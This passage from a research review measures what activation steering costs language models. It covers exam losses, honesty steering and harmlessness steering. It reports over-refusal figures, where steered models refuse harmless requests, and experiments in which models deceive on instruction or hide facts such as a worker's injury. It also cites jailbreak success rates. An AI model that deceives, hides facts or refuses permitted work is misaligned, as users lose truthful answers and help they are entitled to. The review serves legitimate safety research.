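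Another approach is to set a minimum coherence and measure the effect above it. *Steering at the Source* sets the minimum at 80. For each coherence level from 80 up to the highest level that every method reaches, it takes the strongest trait score at that coherence or better, then averages these scores. Suppose one setting gives a trait score of 20 at coherence 95, another gives 50 at 88, and a third gives 80 at 70. The third is excluded because its coherence is below 80. The strongest score is 50 from coherence 80 to 88 and 20 from 88 to 95, so the average over the whole range is (8 × 50 + 7 × 20) / 15 = 36.

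By this measure, ordinary steering of the residual stream could amplify traits in Qwen2.5-7B only a little. Starting from a neutral prompt, the average was 14.3 out of 100 for evil and 17.8 for humour, though steering a few single attention heads did better on most traits. This score is better than the others for judging the usable range of steering, because it directly gives the effect available at acceptable quality. But it relies entirely on the judge, and the threshold of 80 is as debatable as any other.

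### Small losses on MMLU

Early evidence suggested that steering reduces capability very little. Panickssery and colleagues tested seven vectors on two-option MMLU questions at multipliers of +1 and −1. The average probability on the right answer stayed between 0.57 and 0.65, compared with 0.63 without steering.

Six of the seven behaviours in these averages have a clearly safer direction: more refusal and more acceptance of correction, and less hallucination, sycophancy, survival instinct and coordination with other AI systems. Steering in the safer direction lowered the score for five of the six and gave an average of 0.60, compared with 0.63 both for steering the other way and for no steering. The safer direction therefore removed about a quarter of the model's margin over guessing. With 570 questions, any single difference of 0.01 or 0.02 could be chance, and six vectors in one model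 don't establish a general rule. Still, "almost unchanged" fits the average over both directions better than the direction a safety team would use.

*Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* (Li, Fastowski and colleagues, 2026) measured how steering changed the accuracy of six chat models with 3 to 32 billion parameters. It used vectors for three behaviours, none of them honesty or harmlessness, with multipliers of ±1.5. The models were tested on MMLU and on TriviaQA, a set of factual questions that the model answers in words. The paper describes the largest changes in accuracy as typically below 5%.

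| Model | MMLU without steering | Lowest and highest with steering | Largest TriviaQA change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3B | 66.6 | 66.5 to 67.1 | 0.0 |
| Qwen 7B | 46.1 | 42.9 to 58.4 | 0.0 |
| Qwen 14B | 78.2 | 75.0 to 78.4 | 0.0 |
| Qwen 32B | 82.7 | 81.1 to 81.4 | 0.0 |
| Gemma 7B | 22.0 | 22.0 to 22.0 | 1.1 |
| Llama 2 7B | 59.6 | 51.1 to 56.0 | 3.7 |

Several of these results are poor evidence of stability. Gemma's 22.0% is below the 25% expected from guessing, so the test probably wasn't measuring its knowledge. All four Qwen models had the same TriviaQA score at every setting, which is hard to explain if the vectors were affecting their answers. Qwen 7B started 20 points below the smaller Qwen 3B on MMLU, and subtracting a self-awareness vector raised its score by 12 points. The subtraction probably changed how often the model answered in the expected format, since it can't have given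 the model new knowledge.

Among the more informative results, MMLU scores barely changed in Qwen 3B and fell by at most about 3 points in the two largest models. In Llama 2 7B Chat, however, all six steered settings scored 3.6 to 8.5 points below the unsteered model. The largest loss is about a quarter of the model's margin over guessing. Adding and subtracting each vector both lowered scores, as the U-shaped curves of Taimeskhanov and colleagues would suggest.

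### Collapse at larger strengths

Soo and colleagues tested a much wider range of strengths on Gemma-2-2B. They scaled every vector to norm 1, so a steering scale of 40 means adding a vector of norm 40 to the residual stream. With contrastive activation addition, Panickssery and colleagues' method, perplexity stayed close to normal up to a scale of about 40 and then climbed. Accuracy on MMLU and MMLU-Pro stayed roughly steady below a scale of about 50, fell sharply between 50 and 150, and ended near zero.

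They found the same bend with three other methods, all of which use sparse autoencoders, networks that break activations into more interpretable features. The simplest method, which adds the vector for a single feature, already raised perplexity noticeably at steering strengths below 40. The similar curves suggest that much of the damage comes from the size of the edit, even when researchers choose its direction carefully.

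Accuracy near zero is far below the guessing rate on either exam, so the steered models had probably stopped giving valid answers. The lowest part of the curve may therefore reflect lost coherence more than lost knowledge. Soo and colleagues describe the text from every method as absurdly incoherent above a scale of 150.

At low scales, contrastive activation addition and two of the other methods scored slightly higher on MMLU-Pro than the unsteered model. Soo and colleagues suggest that a small vector may act as beneficial noise, but chance is at least as good an explanation. They used only ten questions from each subject category, or about 140 questions, so three extra correct answers would raise the score by 2 points.

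*Steering at the Source* found that MMLU scores on both of its main models stayed within 0.5% of normal for every trait except hallucination, even at steering strengths where the model's writing had already become incoherent. But in Soo and colleagues' experiments, exam scores and text quality both collapsed.

### Why the results differ

Differences in steering strength account for part of the disagreement. Panickssery and colleagues tested MMLU only with multipliers up to ±1, and Li and colleagues went only slightly further. The small losses they found are consistent with the flat part of Soo and colleagues' curve, although the multipliers and scales aren't directly comparable.

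Output length probably explains why MMLU and coherence scores diverge within the same model, which steering strength can't explain. An independent 1% chance of error per token would spoil about 95% of 300-token responses, but only 28% of 33-token responses and 1% of one-letter answers like those on MMLU. Soo and colleagues judged coherence on 33-token completions, so even their coherence scores may understate the damage to a normal chat response.

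In *Steering at the Source*, the model also chose tokens differently in the two tests, always picking the most likely one in MMLU but sampling tokens according to their probabilities in the coherence test. If steering lowers the probability of the right token from 0.95 to 0.6, a model that picks the most likely token still gets it right every time, but one that samples gets it wrong 40% of the time. Part of the gap between the MMLU and coherence results may therefore come from this difference.

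Finally, the studies steered different tokens. *Steering at the Source* added its vector only to the response, so the model processed each exam question without steering and was steered only during a very short answer. Soo and colleagues describe adding their vectors at every token position. If they did the same in the exams, their model was also steered while processing the question, which would help explain why their exam scores collapsed.

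A drop in MMLU score after steering is good evidence of damage, provided the unsteered score is believable. A stable score is much weaker evidence that the steered model still works, because MMLU doesn't test for most of the ways steering can spoil a response.

### Mathematics, code and agentic tasks

Accumulated errors should matter most on long tasks, but few studies measure how steering toward honesty or harmlessness affects multi-step mathematics, programming or agentic work (tasks where a model takes many actions with tools). None of the four studies compared here has a dedicated test of these. MMLU-Pro comes closest because its questions need more reasoning, but they are still multiple choice. MT-Bench has only ten questions each on maths and coding.

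Small losses on short tests could become large ones on long tasks. If a model completes each step correctly 99% of the time, it finishes a 50-step task without error 61% of the time. If steering lowers the rate per step to 97%, that falls to 22%. Real agents can notice and repair some mistakes, so they would succeed more often than this calculation suggests. But steering might also weaken their ability to notice mistakes, which short tests don't measure.

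All four studies also used open models with at most 32 billion parameters. Their results may not hold for the much larger models people now use for long tasks.

### Better evaluations

In *Towards Reliable Evaluation of Behavior Steering Interventions in LLMs*, Pres and colleagues (2024) propose four requirements for testing steering. The test should resemble the intended use, account for the probabilities the model gives to different responses, compare behaviours on a common scale, and include baselines. Probabilities matter because sampled text can hide a partial effect. If steering raises the probability of an honest response from 1% to 20%, a reader who sees one response per prompt will usually see no change. When they applied these requirements, contrastive activation addition was less effective for several behaviours than earlier work had reported.

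For a chat assistant, a reasonable minimum set of tests for damage would be a small version of a standard exam, perplexity on high-quality conversations, and judged responses of realistic length, including some over several turns. An agent needs to be tested on complete tasks. Prompting is the obvious baseline, since there is little reason to use steering if a sentence of instructions has the same effect with less damage.

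Researchers should also run every test at the same steering strength, on the same token positions and with the same sampling method. Otherwise they can report the behaviour of a strongly steered model alongside the exam score of a weakly steered one. Reporting how many answers were in a valid format would also help readers distinguish a model that has lost knowledge from one that can no longer answer a multiple-choice question with a letter.

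## What steering toward honesty costs

Early experiments steered small models toward truthfulness, and the main side effect was evasive answers. More recent experiments steer models with up to 70 billion parameters toward honesty, even when the prompt tells them to deceive. Steering makes those models considerably more honest, but it can lower their exam scores and make them much worse at ordinary requests.

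### Truthful answers and evasive answers

In *Inference-Time Intervention*, Li, Patel and colleagues (2023) looked for a gap between what a model represents and what it writes. (They are a different team from the one that later tested MMLU on six chat models.) They trained simple classifiers on the activations of LLaMA-7B, an early open model from Meta, to tell true answers from false ones. On TruthfulQA, these classifiers were 40 percentage points more accurate than the model's own answers. Part of this gap is expected, because random guessing between true and false is right half the time, while the model has to produce an answer. Still, the result suggests that the model often has information it doesn't use in its answers.

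Their method edits individual attention heads. The attention step in each layer consists of many heads, which each read earlier tokens and add their own vector to the residual stream. Li and Patel's team trained one classifier per head on 5,918 question-and-answer pairs from TruthfulQA. Many classifiers did no better than chance, while the best reached 83.3%. They then selected the K heads with the most accurate classifiers and changed each one's output at every step of writing:

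new output = old output + α × σ × θ

Here θ is a unit-length direction pointing toward true answers, and σ is the standard deviation of that head's activations along it. At α = 2, each selected head's output moves by two standard deviations. The method leaves the other heads in that layer alone to try to limit side effects.

No theory predicted the best values of K and α, so they tried a range of both. As α increases, truthfulness comes into conflict with helpfulness. TruthfulQA counts "I have no comment" as a truthful answer, because it contains nothing false, so a model could get a perfect truthfulness score without answering anything. The main score therefore multiplies the truthful share of answers by the informative share. Some invented numbers show how the best strength can lie in the middle:

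| Steering | Truthful | Informative | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40% | 95% | 0.38 |
| Moderate | 70% | 80% | 0.56 |
| Strong | 90% | 50% | 0.45 |

The product can still overstate how well evasive models perform. If every uninformative answer in the last row is truthful, only 40% of the answers are both truthful and informative, while the product is 45%.

The evasiveness may come partly from the training data. "I have no comment" is the reference answer to some TruthfulQA questions, so a direction learned from the dataset's truthful answers probably points partly toward declining to answer.

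On Alpaca, a version of LLaMA trained to follow instructions, the method raised the truthfulness score from 32.5% to 65.1%. Li and colleagues advise users to choose α by trial and error, setting it higher if they are very worried about false answers and lower if they also need helpful ones.

To limit the damage, they measured cross-entropy on web text and the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the original and steered next-token probabilities. The divergence is zero only when the probabilities are unchanged, so it can detect changes that leave cross-entropy the same. Steering also slightly improved scores on three other benchmarks, which is some evidence that it didn't harm accuracy elsewhere.

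### How far truthfulness moves within a perplexity limit

Von Rütte and colleagues applied their perplexity limit of 10 to all four of their models, including Mistral. The table gives the share of truthful answers at the strongest steering that stayed within this limit in each direction.

| Model | Steered away from truthfulness | Steered toward truthfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral | 22% | 78% |
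| Mistral Instruct | 18% | 75% |
| Llama 2 | 20% | 66% |
| Llama 2 Chat | 36% | 71% |

Mistral's 56-point range is the difference between the model steered toward falsehood and the model steered toward truth, so the gain over the unsteered model is smaller. Each setting used only 64 prompts, so a score of 78% has a margin of error of about 10 points either way.

A perplexity limit of 10 doesn't guarantee good writing either, since it allows perplexity to double for a model that starts at 5. These experiments show that steering has a large effect on truthfulness before the model stops predicting text reasonably well, but not that the steered models would make good assistants.

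### Honesty when the prompt demands deception

Herbster and colleagues tested honesty more directly than TruthfulQA does. Their prompts describe a mistake the model made, then tell the model to deflect questions about that mistake.

The steering vector came from 50 scenarios, and Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, an open chat model from Meta, was tested on 112 others. A second language model, which had access to the concealed fact, scored each response for honesty from 0 to 100. Scores below 15 mean confident deception, 60 to 75 partial disclosure, and 90 or more full disclosure.

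| System prompt | Steering | Honesty | Coherence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tells the model to deceive | None | 24 | 94 |
| Tells the model to deceive | Uniform, α = 4 | 75 | 89 |
| Tells the model to be honest | None | 93 | 95 |

Uniform steering recovered 51 of the 69 points that separate the deceptive prompt from the honest one. Coherence stayed above 85.5, the paper's 90% threshold.

Some of the steered model's responses were probably still deceptive, even though its average score was 75. The stated error on that average is ±2.9. If this is a standard error, as in the paper's later tables, the steered model's individual scores had a standard deviation of about 31 points, compared with about 8 for the model given an honest prompt.

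The damage was much greater on ordinary tasks. Steering at the same strength lowered MMLU accuracy from 82.2% by about 13 points, nearly a quarter of the model's margin over guessing. On AlpacaEval, the steered model won only about 9% of comparisons with the unsteered model, where 50% would mean no loss. At α = 5, it won about 3%.

A model with a coherence score of 89 could lose so many comparisons partly because a response can be coherent without being useful. The coherence score also comes from scenarios where the prompt demanded deception and the vector worked against it. AlpacaEval contains ordinary requests with no deception to correct, so there the vector can only distort the model's behaviour. A company that left this kind of steering on permanently would accept that distortion on every request, but benefit only on the few where the model would otherwise have lied.

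Another cost is repetition in longer conversations. Herbster and colleagues ran 20 five-turn scenarios in which the user asked about a different part of a concealed failure each turn. Uniform steering kept the model honest and coherent throughout, but the model reused sentences and phrases from earlier turns more than it did under the selective methods they tested. Some repetition is natural when a user keeps asking about the same failure, and even the unsteered models repeated themselves more as the conversation went on.

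The trade-off was better on Qwen3.6-27B, a smaller open model from Alibaba. Uniform steering raised its honesty score from 31 to 80 and lowered coherence only from 94 to 93. With an honest prompt, the honesty score was 94. The MMLU loss that the paper reports for uniform steering on Qwen came from steering toward compassion, not honesty. The large losses on Llama may therefore be partly specific to that model.

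### Overshooting the honest range

Uniform steering at α = 4 pushes activations far beyond where honest ones normally lie. Each unit of α shifts an activation by the distance between the dishonest and honest averages, so an average dishonest activation ends up three times that distance past the honest average, and an average honest one four times. On Qwen, the strongest uniform steering moved activations to about 50 standard deviations beyond the honest average.

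Both explanations of the damage, unfamiliar activations and shifted log-odds, predict a high cost from an edit this large.

It's less clear why such a large push is necessary. The instruction to deceive probably affects activations in many directions, and the steering vector reverses only one of them. A bigger push along that direction may compensate for the others but also distort activations that needed no correction.

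### Choosing the settings on the test scenarios

The honesty scores may be slightly too high because of how Herbster and colleagues chose the settings. For uniform steering on Llama, they tried all 800 combinations of 80 layers, five strengths and two choices of token positions. They picked the one with the most honest responses among those that passed the coherence threshold. The paper describes no separate validation set, so they appear to have chosen the settings on the same 112 scenarios they used for the final scores.

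The best of 800 noisy averages is likely to be inflated by chance, but probably by only a few points, since the differences between layers were large compared with the error at any one setting. The same setting also raised honesty from 53.6% to 77.1% on MASK, a separate benchmark that tests whether models contradict their own beliefs under pressure, and tuning to the 112 scenarios can't explain that gain.

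The MMLU and AlpacaEval losses don't have this problem, because Herbster and colleagues didn't use those scores to choose the settings. But that also means they weren't looking for the setting with the smallest loss. A weaker setting might have kept much of the honesty with smaller losses.

### Some honesty vectors cost far more than others

The damage also depends on which activations the vector comes from. Luikham (2026), in *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception*, compared vectors from the last prompt token with vectors from the response tokens in Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. The study covered instructed deception, where the prompt tells the model to deceive, and spontaneous deception, where the prompt only provides a motive. In one scenario, the model compiles a factory's safety logs after a faulty guard has led to a worker's injury, and the prompt mentions that reporting this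 will bring heavy fines.

Luikham distinguished fabrication, where the model makes things up, from omission, where it leaves relevant facts out. To make the model more honest, he subtracted a deception vector from every token at layers 19 to 32. He then measured perplexity on WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia articles. Without steering, it was 4.81. These are the results for suppressing fabrication:

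| Source of the vector | α = −0.5 | α = −1 | α = −1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructed deception, last prompt token | 5.23 | 7.28 | 13.85 |
| Spontaneous deception, last prompt token | 5.46 | 8.11 | 14.64 |
| Instructed deception, response tokens | 7.99 | 48.17 | 276 |
| Spontaneous deception, response tokens | 7.62 | 44.13 | 401 |
| Random vectors (range) | 4.86–4.90 | 5.12–5.21 | 5.67–5.85 |

At α = −1.5, the prompt vectors roughly tripled perplexity, while the response vectors multiplied it by 57 and 83. Random vectors raised it by no more than 22%, so the size of an edit can't explain the damage by itself, and direction must matter too. Soo and colleagues had found similar damage curves for several steering methods, but those methods all used meaningful directions, which may do more harm than random ones of the same size.

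The log-odds theory probably explains this. A random vector probably affects most likely tokens by similar amounts, so it changes their relative probabilities very little. A vector from response tokens may cause the most damage because honest and deceptive responses differ in wording as well as intent, and the vector captures both. A vector from the last prompt token can't capture that difference in wording because the model hasn't written anything yet. Luikham didn't test this explanation.

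The more damaging vectors were also less effective. When prompted to fabricate, the model had an average fabrication score of 91.0 out of 100. At α = −1, the prompt vector from instructed deception lowered the score to 6.9, while the corresponding response vector lowered it only to 19.1. Choosing a better vector can therefore both improve honesty and reduce the damage.

The best vectors gave most of their benefit at moderate strengths. The next table uses prompt vectors from instructed deception. It shows that the model fabricated information when the prompt instructed it to, and left out information when the prompt only gave it a motive to deceive.

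| α | Instructed fabrication | Perplexity | Spontaneous omission | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 91.0 | 4.81 | 49.7 | 4.81 |
| −0.5 | 66.5 | 5.23 | 25.6 | 5.25 |
| −1 | 6.9 | 7.28 | 17.4 | 7.32 |
| −1.5 | 6.1 | 13.85 | 14.2 | 13.44 |

Steering cut spontaneous omission by nearly half and raised perplexity by 9%. Instructed fabrication was harder to suppress, and nearly eliminating it raised perplexity by 51%. Changing the steering coefficient from −1 to −1.5 made the model barely more honest and almost doubled perplexity. The best strength depends on how strongly the prompt pushes the model to deceive. A setting strong enough for a malicious prompt would needlessly degrade the model when a prompt only mildly encourages deception.

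Cross-entropy rises roughly as the square law predicts, though somewhat more steeply. For the fabrication vector in this table, doubling α from −0.5 to −1 multiplied the rise by about five, rather than the predicted four.

Steering too strongly toward honesty can make a model look less honest. With the response vector from spontaneous deception at α = −1.5, the omission score rose from 49.7 to 75.4, while coherence fell from 100 to 56. This is probably because badly degraded text leaves out the relevant facts, which the judge counts as omission.

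Any disturbance can also turn some deceptive responses into honest ones. In the spontaneous scenarios where the unsteered model fabricated, the two prompt vectors at α = −1 made about 97% and 86% of responses honest, compared with 35% for random vectors. The percentages imply a sample of only about 29 scenarios, so the exact rates are uncertain, but the prompt vectors clearly had more effect than the random ones.

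Perplexity indicated much more damage than the coherence scores did. On the spontaneous fabrication scenarios, the vector that raised perplexity to 401 still left an average coherence score of 80. The model always chose the most likely token in these tests, so many losses of confidence did not change its output. The judge was also lenient. It gave an average of 49.8 to the responses it scored below 90 for coherence, while a human rater gave them an average of 24.3. Its judgements of deception also became less reliable under strong steering. They agreed with the human's 73% of the time at a strength of 1.5, compared with about 87% at lower strengths.

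Honesty vectors are usually chosen by how well they detect truthfulness, but this may not find the best ones for steering. Li and colleagues chose attention heads by how accurately a classifier could detect truth from them, and von Rütte and colleagues found that vectors that detected truthfulness better also steered it better. But in Luikham's experiments, the most effective steering vectors came from the last prompt token, where a classifier predicted with only 53% accuracy whether the model was about to deceive spontaneously. Researchers who want an effective vector with few side effects should therefore test its effects directly rather than rely on how well it detects deception.

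### Is steering better than prompting or fine-tuning?

Researchers disagree about whether honesty steering works well enough to be useful. According to Herbster and colleagues, *Evaluating Honesty and Lie Detection Techniques on a Diverse Suite of Dishonest Models* (Wang, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025) found that steering had only a weak effect and that fine-tuning worked better. Herbster and colleagues compare a 15% reduction in dishonesty in that earlier work with a 60% reduction from their best selective method on MASK. They attribute much of the difference to the contrast data used to make the vector and to the choice of layer.

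Their uniform method reduced dishonesty on MASK by about half, so selective steering can't account for most of the improvement, which fits their explanation. Steering at very early or very late layers had little effect on honesty, which is direct evidence that the layer matters. The evidence about the contrast data is weaker. To test the data's effect, researchers would need to compare vectors made from the old and new data in the same model, at the same layer and with the same method. Until someone does, it's hard to know how much of the difference comes from the data rather than from other differences between the two studies.

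Even if steering works, it may not be the best option. In Herbster and colleagues' scenarios, an honest system prompt gave better honesty and coherence scores than uniform steering.

Steering makes more sense when someone else controls the prompt, as when a company lets customers write their own system prompts. But the company could also add its own instruction after the customer's. Herbster and colleagues didn't test how well that would work against a prompt that demands deception, though it's the obvious alternative and easy to add. Steering may also have an advantage when the dishonesty comes from training, since a model trained to hide something may ignore a request to be honest.

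Fine-tuning has side effects too. When Li and colleagues fine-tuned LLaMA-7B to give truthful answers, cross-entropy and divergence on web text rose drastically unless they alternated this training with training on ordinary web text. A fair comparison would measure honesty, exam scores and response quality for all three approaches on the same model. The honesty results for steering are strong enough to justify that comparison, but they don't show that steering would do better than the other two.

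The largest models in these experiments are the two Llama models with 70 billion parameters, both released in 2024. Today's leading models are far more capable, and their developers would need to measure again how much steering improves honesty and how much it degrades performance. The difference between Llama and Qwen suggests that developers can't reliably predict either effect from another model's results.

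## What steering toward harmlessness costs

Steering toward harmlessness, like steering toward honesty, can make a model's answers worse. It can also cause over-refusal, where the model refuses harmless requests. Most harmlessness vectors push a model toward refusing any request, so some over-refusal is hard to avoid.

### Building a vector from refusals

Stickland, Lyzhov and colleagues (2024), in *Steering Without Side Effects*, built a typical harmlessness vector for Llama-2-7b-chat, one of the models Panickssery and colleagues steered. They paired each harmful request, such as how to hotwire a car, with a refusal and a response that starts giving instructions. They subtracted the mean activation at the last token of the complying responses from the mean at the last token of the refusals, and added the resulting vector at every token position in 21 of the model's 32 layers.

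The requests in these pairs are all harmful, so refusing is always the right response. The pairs contain no information about when refusing would be wrong.

Stickland and colleagues measured usefulness with MT-Bench, where worse answers and needless refusals both lower the score.

### A strength sweep on Llama 2

The paper measured safety with two kinds of attack. The ordinary attacks were inappropriate requests, many in formats known to get around safety training. The stronger attack succeeded against the unsteered model 92% of the time. The table follows the paper's convention, in which a more negative steering strength means a stronger push toward harmlessness.

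| Safeguard | MT-Bench | Ordinary attacks that succeed | Stronger attacks that succeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.53 | 20.3% | 92% |
| Steering, −0.25 | 6.24 | 19.5% | 88% |
| Steering, −0.5 | 6.05 | 19.3% | 86% |
| Steering, −0.75 | 4.67 | 17.6% | 74% |
| Fine-tuning | 6.43 | 14.3% | 78% |
| Prompt: the request is suspicious | 3.54 | 11.6% | 90% |
| Prompt: the user is suspicious | 4.44 | 15.2% | 88% |

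Dividing the MT-Bench points lost by the percentage points of attack success removed gives a price for each step:

| Step | MT-Bench points lost | Lost per point of ordinary attacks prevented | Lost per point of stronger attacks prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to −0.5 | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.08 |
| −0.5 to −0.75 | 1.38 | 0.81 | 0.12 |

Increasing the strength of steering toward harmlessness by half, from −0.5 to −0.75, nearly quadrupled the total loss on MT-Bench, to 1.86 points. This is a severe loss, since Stickland and colleagues compare losing one point to halving the computation used to train the original model.

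These estimates are rough because the samples were small. The stronger attack used 50 requests, so the drop from 92% to 86% is a difference of three requests and could be chance. The drop to 74% is a difference of nine, which is better evidence of a real effect. MT-Bench has 80 questions, so the small losses at −0.25 and −0.5 are also uncertain, though the loss at −0.75 is too large to dismiss.

The ordinary attack figures may also overstate the benefit of strong steering. The judge, GPT-3.5, is instructed to count nonsensical output as unproblematic. If steering reduces a harmful response to gibberish, the attack therefore counts as a failure, even though the model hasn't learned to refuse.

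Even with these allowances, steering alone protected this model poorly. At the strongest setting, 37 of the 50 stronger attacks still succeeded, and the model had become much less useful. Stickland and colleagues recommend using steering alongside fine-tuning rather than replacing it, and advise against relying on steering where avoiding failures is crucial.

### Fine-tuning and cautious prompts

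Fine-tuning on the same harmlessness data blocked more ordinary attacks than steering did at any strength, and it lowered the MT-Bench score by only 0.10. The score fell by 0.02 for each point of ordinary attacks prevented, compared with 0.48 for moderate steering. Against the stronger attack, fine-tuning and the strongest steering differed by only two requests out of 50, so neither was clearly better.

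Fine-tuning took about 50 minutes on one graphics processor. Half of its 768 examples were ordinary conversations with GPT-4's responses as the preferred answers, which probably helped the model stay useful. The steering vector came from the refusal data alone, so the comparison between the two methods partly reflects this extra data. Still, developers can easily add ordinary conversations when fine-tuning, which is a practical advantage.

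Adding weak steering to the fine-tuned model brought little further benefit. The success rate of ordinary attacks fell by 0.9 points and the MT-Bench score by 0.26, while the stronger attack succeeded slightly more often. Stronger steering didn't lower attack success any further, perhaps because the steering vector and the fine-tuning were based on similar data.

One of the two cautious prompts told the model that the next instruction seemed suspicious, and the other told it that the user had been flagged as suspicious. Both blocked more ordinary attacks than steering did, but they lowered the MT-Bench score by 2 to 3 points because the model refused too many harmless requests. These are harsh prompts to attach to every request, so they don't represent the best that prompting can do.

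This experiment tested one vector on one small model, Llama 2, from 2023. Newer models have had different safety training and may follow a cautious prompt with better judgement, so the attack rates and the ranking of the safeguards may not apply to them. Stickland and colleagues also reduced the side effects of steering by training the model to tolerate it and by steering only the prompts that a classifier flagged.

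### Why a fixed vector causes over-refusal

Suppose a model gives each request a refusal score and refuses whenever the score is above zero. Steering with a fixed vector adds the same amount to every score.

| Request | Unsteered | Steered by +1.5 | Steered by +3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Help with a burglary | 3 | 4.5 | 6 |
| The same request, disguised as fiction | −2 | −0.5 | 1 |
| How to kill a Python process | −1 | 0.5 | 2 |
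| A cake recipe | −6 | −4.5 | −3 |

A push of 1.5 makes the model refuse the programming question and prevents no harm. A push of 3 makes it refuse the disguised request too, but it still refuses the programming question. No strength makes it refuse only the disguised request, because adding the same amount to every score never changes the order of the scores. In this simplified example, steering only lowers the threshold for refusing and doesn't help the model judge which requests are harmful.

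Lowering the threshold can still be worthwhile, as it was when Zou and colleagues steered Vicuna against adversarial suffixes. The suffixes had probably left many harmful requests just below the threshold, so a small push was enough to move them over it. Real models are more complicated than this example, since later layers can respond differently to the same push depending on the request.

Some methods of choosing a steering vector may increase over-refusal. *What Drives Representation Steering?* (2026) scores candidate refusal vectors partly by how strongly they make a model refuse harmless prompts. This is a reasonable way to find a vector that controls refusal, but it favours vectors that cause the over-refusal a company deploying the model would want to avoid.

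Steering directions for different kinds of refusal also have overlapping effects. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) compares refusals due to missing knowledge with refusals on safety grounds. Adding either direction generally made models refuse more prompts they would otherwise accept. The effect was strongest in Llama, moderate in Qwen and smallest in Gemma. The two directions did, however, change the reasons the models gave for refusing.

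*On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models* (2026) reports that a single direction can reliably control safety refusals, but even five directions together can't fully control refusals in general contexts. A vector can therefore control safety refusals very well without improving the decision about when to use it.

### When "appropriate" turns into "compliant"

Von Rütte and colleagues tried to steer models toward appropriate behaviour, which meant refusing toxic requests and complying with harmless ones. For their data, they took real user prompts of both kinds and had Mistral-7B-Instruct write a complying and a refusing response to each. They labelled writing a configuration file for a programmer as appropriate, for example, and refusing to discuss the progress of AI as inappropriate.

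The vector nevertheless changed how often the model complied overall. In Mistral 7B, with perplexity below 10, steering one way made the model comply with none of the 64 test prompts, and steering the other way made it comply with 98%. The share of appropriate responses ranged only from 30% to 73%. If about 70% of the prompts were harmless, refusing every prompt would be appropriate about 30% of the time and accepting every prompt about 70% of the time, so steering may not have improved the model's judgement at all.

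At one end of its range, Llama 2 Chat gave 94% appropriate responses. But it had already received extensive safety training, so it probably distinguished the two kinds of request well even without steering.

A small calculation suggests why the vector failed. Suppose an activation has two numbers, where the first is 1 if the request is harmful and the second is 1 if the response refuses. The appropriate cases are (1, 1) and (0, 0), which average to (0.5, 0.5). The inappropriate cases, (1, 0) and (0, 1), have the same average. The difference of means is therefore (0, 0), which gives no direction.

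With real samples the two averages never match exactly, and the small difference between them probably points along whatever varies most in the data. That is likely to be compliance, since half the responses comply and half refuse. This explanation fits the result in Mistral, where the strongest control over compliance came from principal component analysis, which finds the direction of greatest variation without using the labels.

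Models seem to represent appropriateness in some form, since a classifier detected it with about 90% accuracy in the late layers of Llama 2 Chat. However, the classifier uses activations that reflect both the request and the response, whereas a fixed steering vector doesn't change with the request. Appropriate behaviour requires more refusal for some requests and less for others, and a fixed vector can't produce both unless the later layers combine it with the content of the request.

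### How much over-refusal steering causes

*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) steered a Gemma model toward refusal at four strengths and tested it on 100 harmful and 100 harmless requests. One vector came from refusals on safety grounds, another from refusals of incomplete requests.

| α | Safety vector: harmful refused | Safety vector: harmless refused | Incomplete-request vector: harmful refused | Incomplete-request vector: harmless refused |
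|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 97% | 27% | 94% | 20% |
| 30 | 99% | 56% | 92% | 38% |
| 60 | 99% | 96% | 94% | 47% |
| 100 | 100% | 100% | 98% | 88% |

Raising the safety vector's steering strength, α, from 10 to 60 made the model refuse two more harmful requests and 69 more harmless ones. Once a model refuses nearly all the harmful requests in a test, stronger steering can add little except needless refusals.

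The trade-off was better for two models that complied with more harmful requests before steering. *OPIUM* (Aravindan, Rastogi and colleagues, 2026) added a plain refusal vector to Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. Qwen's compliance with harmful requests fell from 32.5% to 14.1%, and the share of harmless requests it answered in full fell from 56.3% to 38.4%. Llama's harmful compliance fell from 25.3% to 15.3%, and its full answers fell from 43.7% to 39.0%. Qwen therefore lost about one percentage point of full answers for each point of harmful compliance prevented, and Llama lost about half a point.

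The harmless requests in this test come from a benchmark for needless refusals, so steering would probably affect everyday requests less. Qwen also still gave at least a partial answer to 88% of the benchmark's harmless requests, down from 95%. But harmless requests greatly outnumber harmful ones in most uses. Suppose that out of a million requests, 1,000 are harmful and 10,000 are harmless but sound sensitive. At Qwen's rates, steering would prevent about 184 harmful responses, but harmless requests would receive about 1,800 fewer full answers, or about ten fewer for every harmful response prevented.

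Vectors for other purposes can also cause over-refusal. In *IDEEA* (2026), steering Llama 2 7B toward truthfulness with Inference-Time Intervention, which edits attention heads, raised refusals to 31% of all answers. Li and colleagues, who tested six chat models on MMLU, found that a vector for opposing LGBTQ rights sharply increased false refusals in Qwen models. That vector pointed partly in the same direction as refusal.

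### Worse answers without any refusals

Lower benchmark scores could simply be another result of over-refusal, if the model declined to answer the questions. O'Brien, Majercak and colleagues (2024) checked for this in *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders*, using Phi-3 Mini, a small Microsoft model. They used a sparse autoencoder to find a feature that was active when the model refused to explain how to make a firebomb, then held that feature at a fixed high value on every request.

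The table compares two such values with a system prompt that advised the model to consider safety. WildGuard contains harmful and harmless requests, some worded adversarially. XSTest includes harmless questions that sound dangerous, such as the one about killing a Python process. GSM8K contains grade-school maths problems.

| Measure | No steering | Feature at 10 | Feature at 12 | Safety prompt |
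|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests refused, WildGuard | 58.3% | 90.7% | 96.0% | 69.5% |
| Harmless requests refused, WildGuard | 6.0% | 40.6% | 68.4% | 18.1% |
| Harmless requests refused, XSTest | 21.6% | 36.4% | 45.6% | 55.2% |
| MMLU accuracy | 68.8% | 58.6% | 36.0% | 68.0% |
| GSM8K accuracy | 82.5% | 70.0% | 35.6% | 83.5% |

O'Brien and colleagues found no refusals among the steered model's benchmark answers, so over-refusal can't explain the losses. At the higher setting, the model lost three-quarters of its margin over random guessing on MMLU. It also chose option C far more often than any other, which suggests that its answers depended less on the questions.

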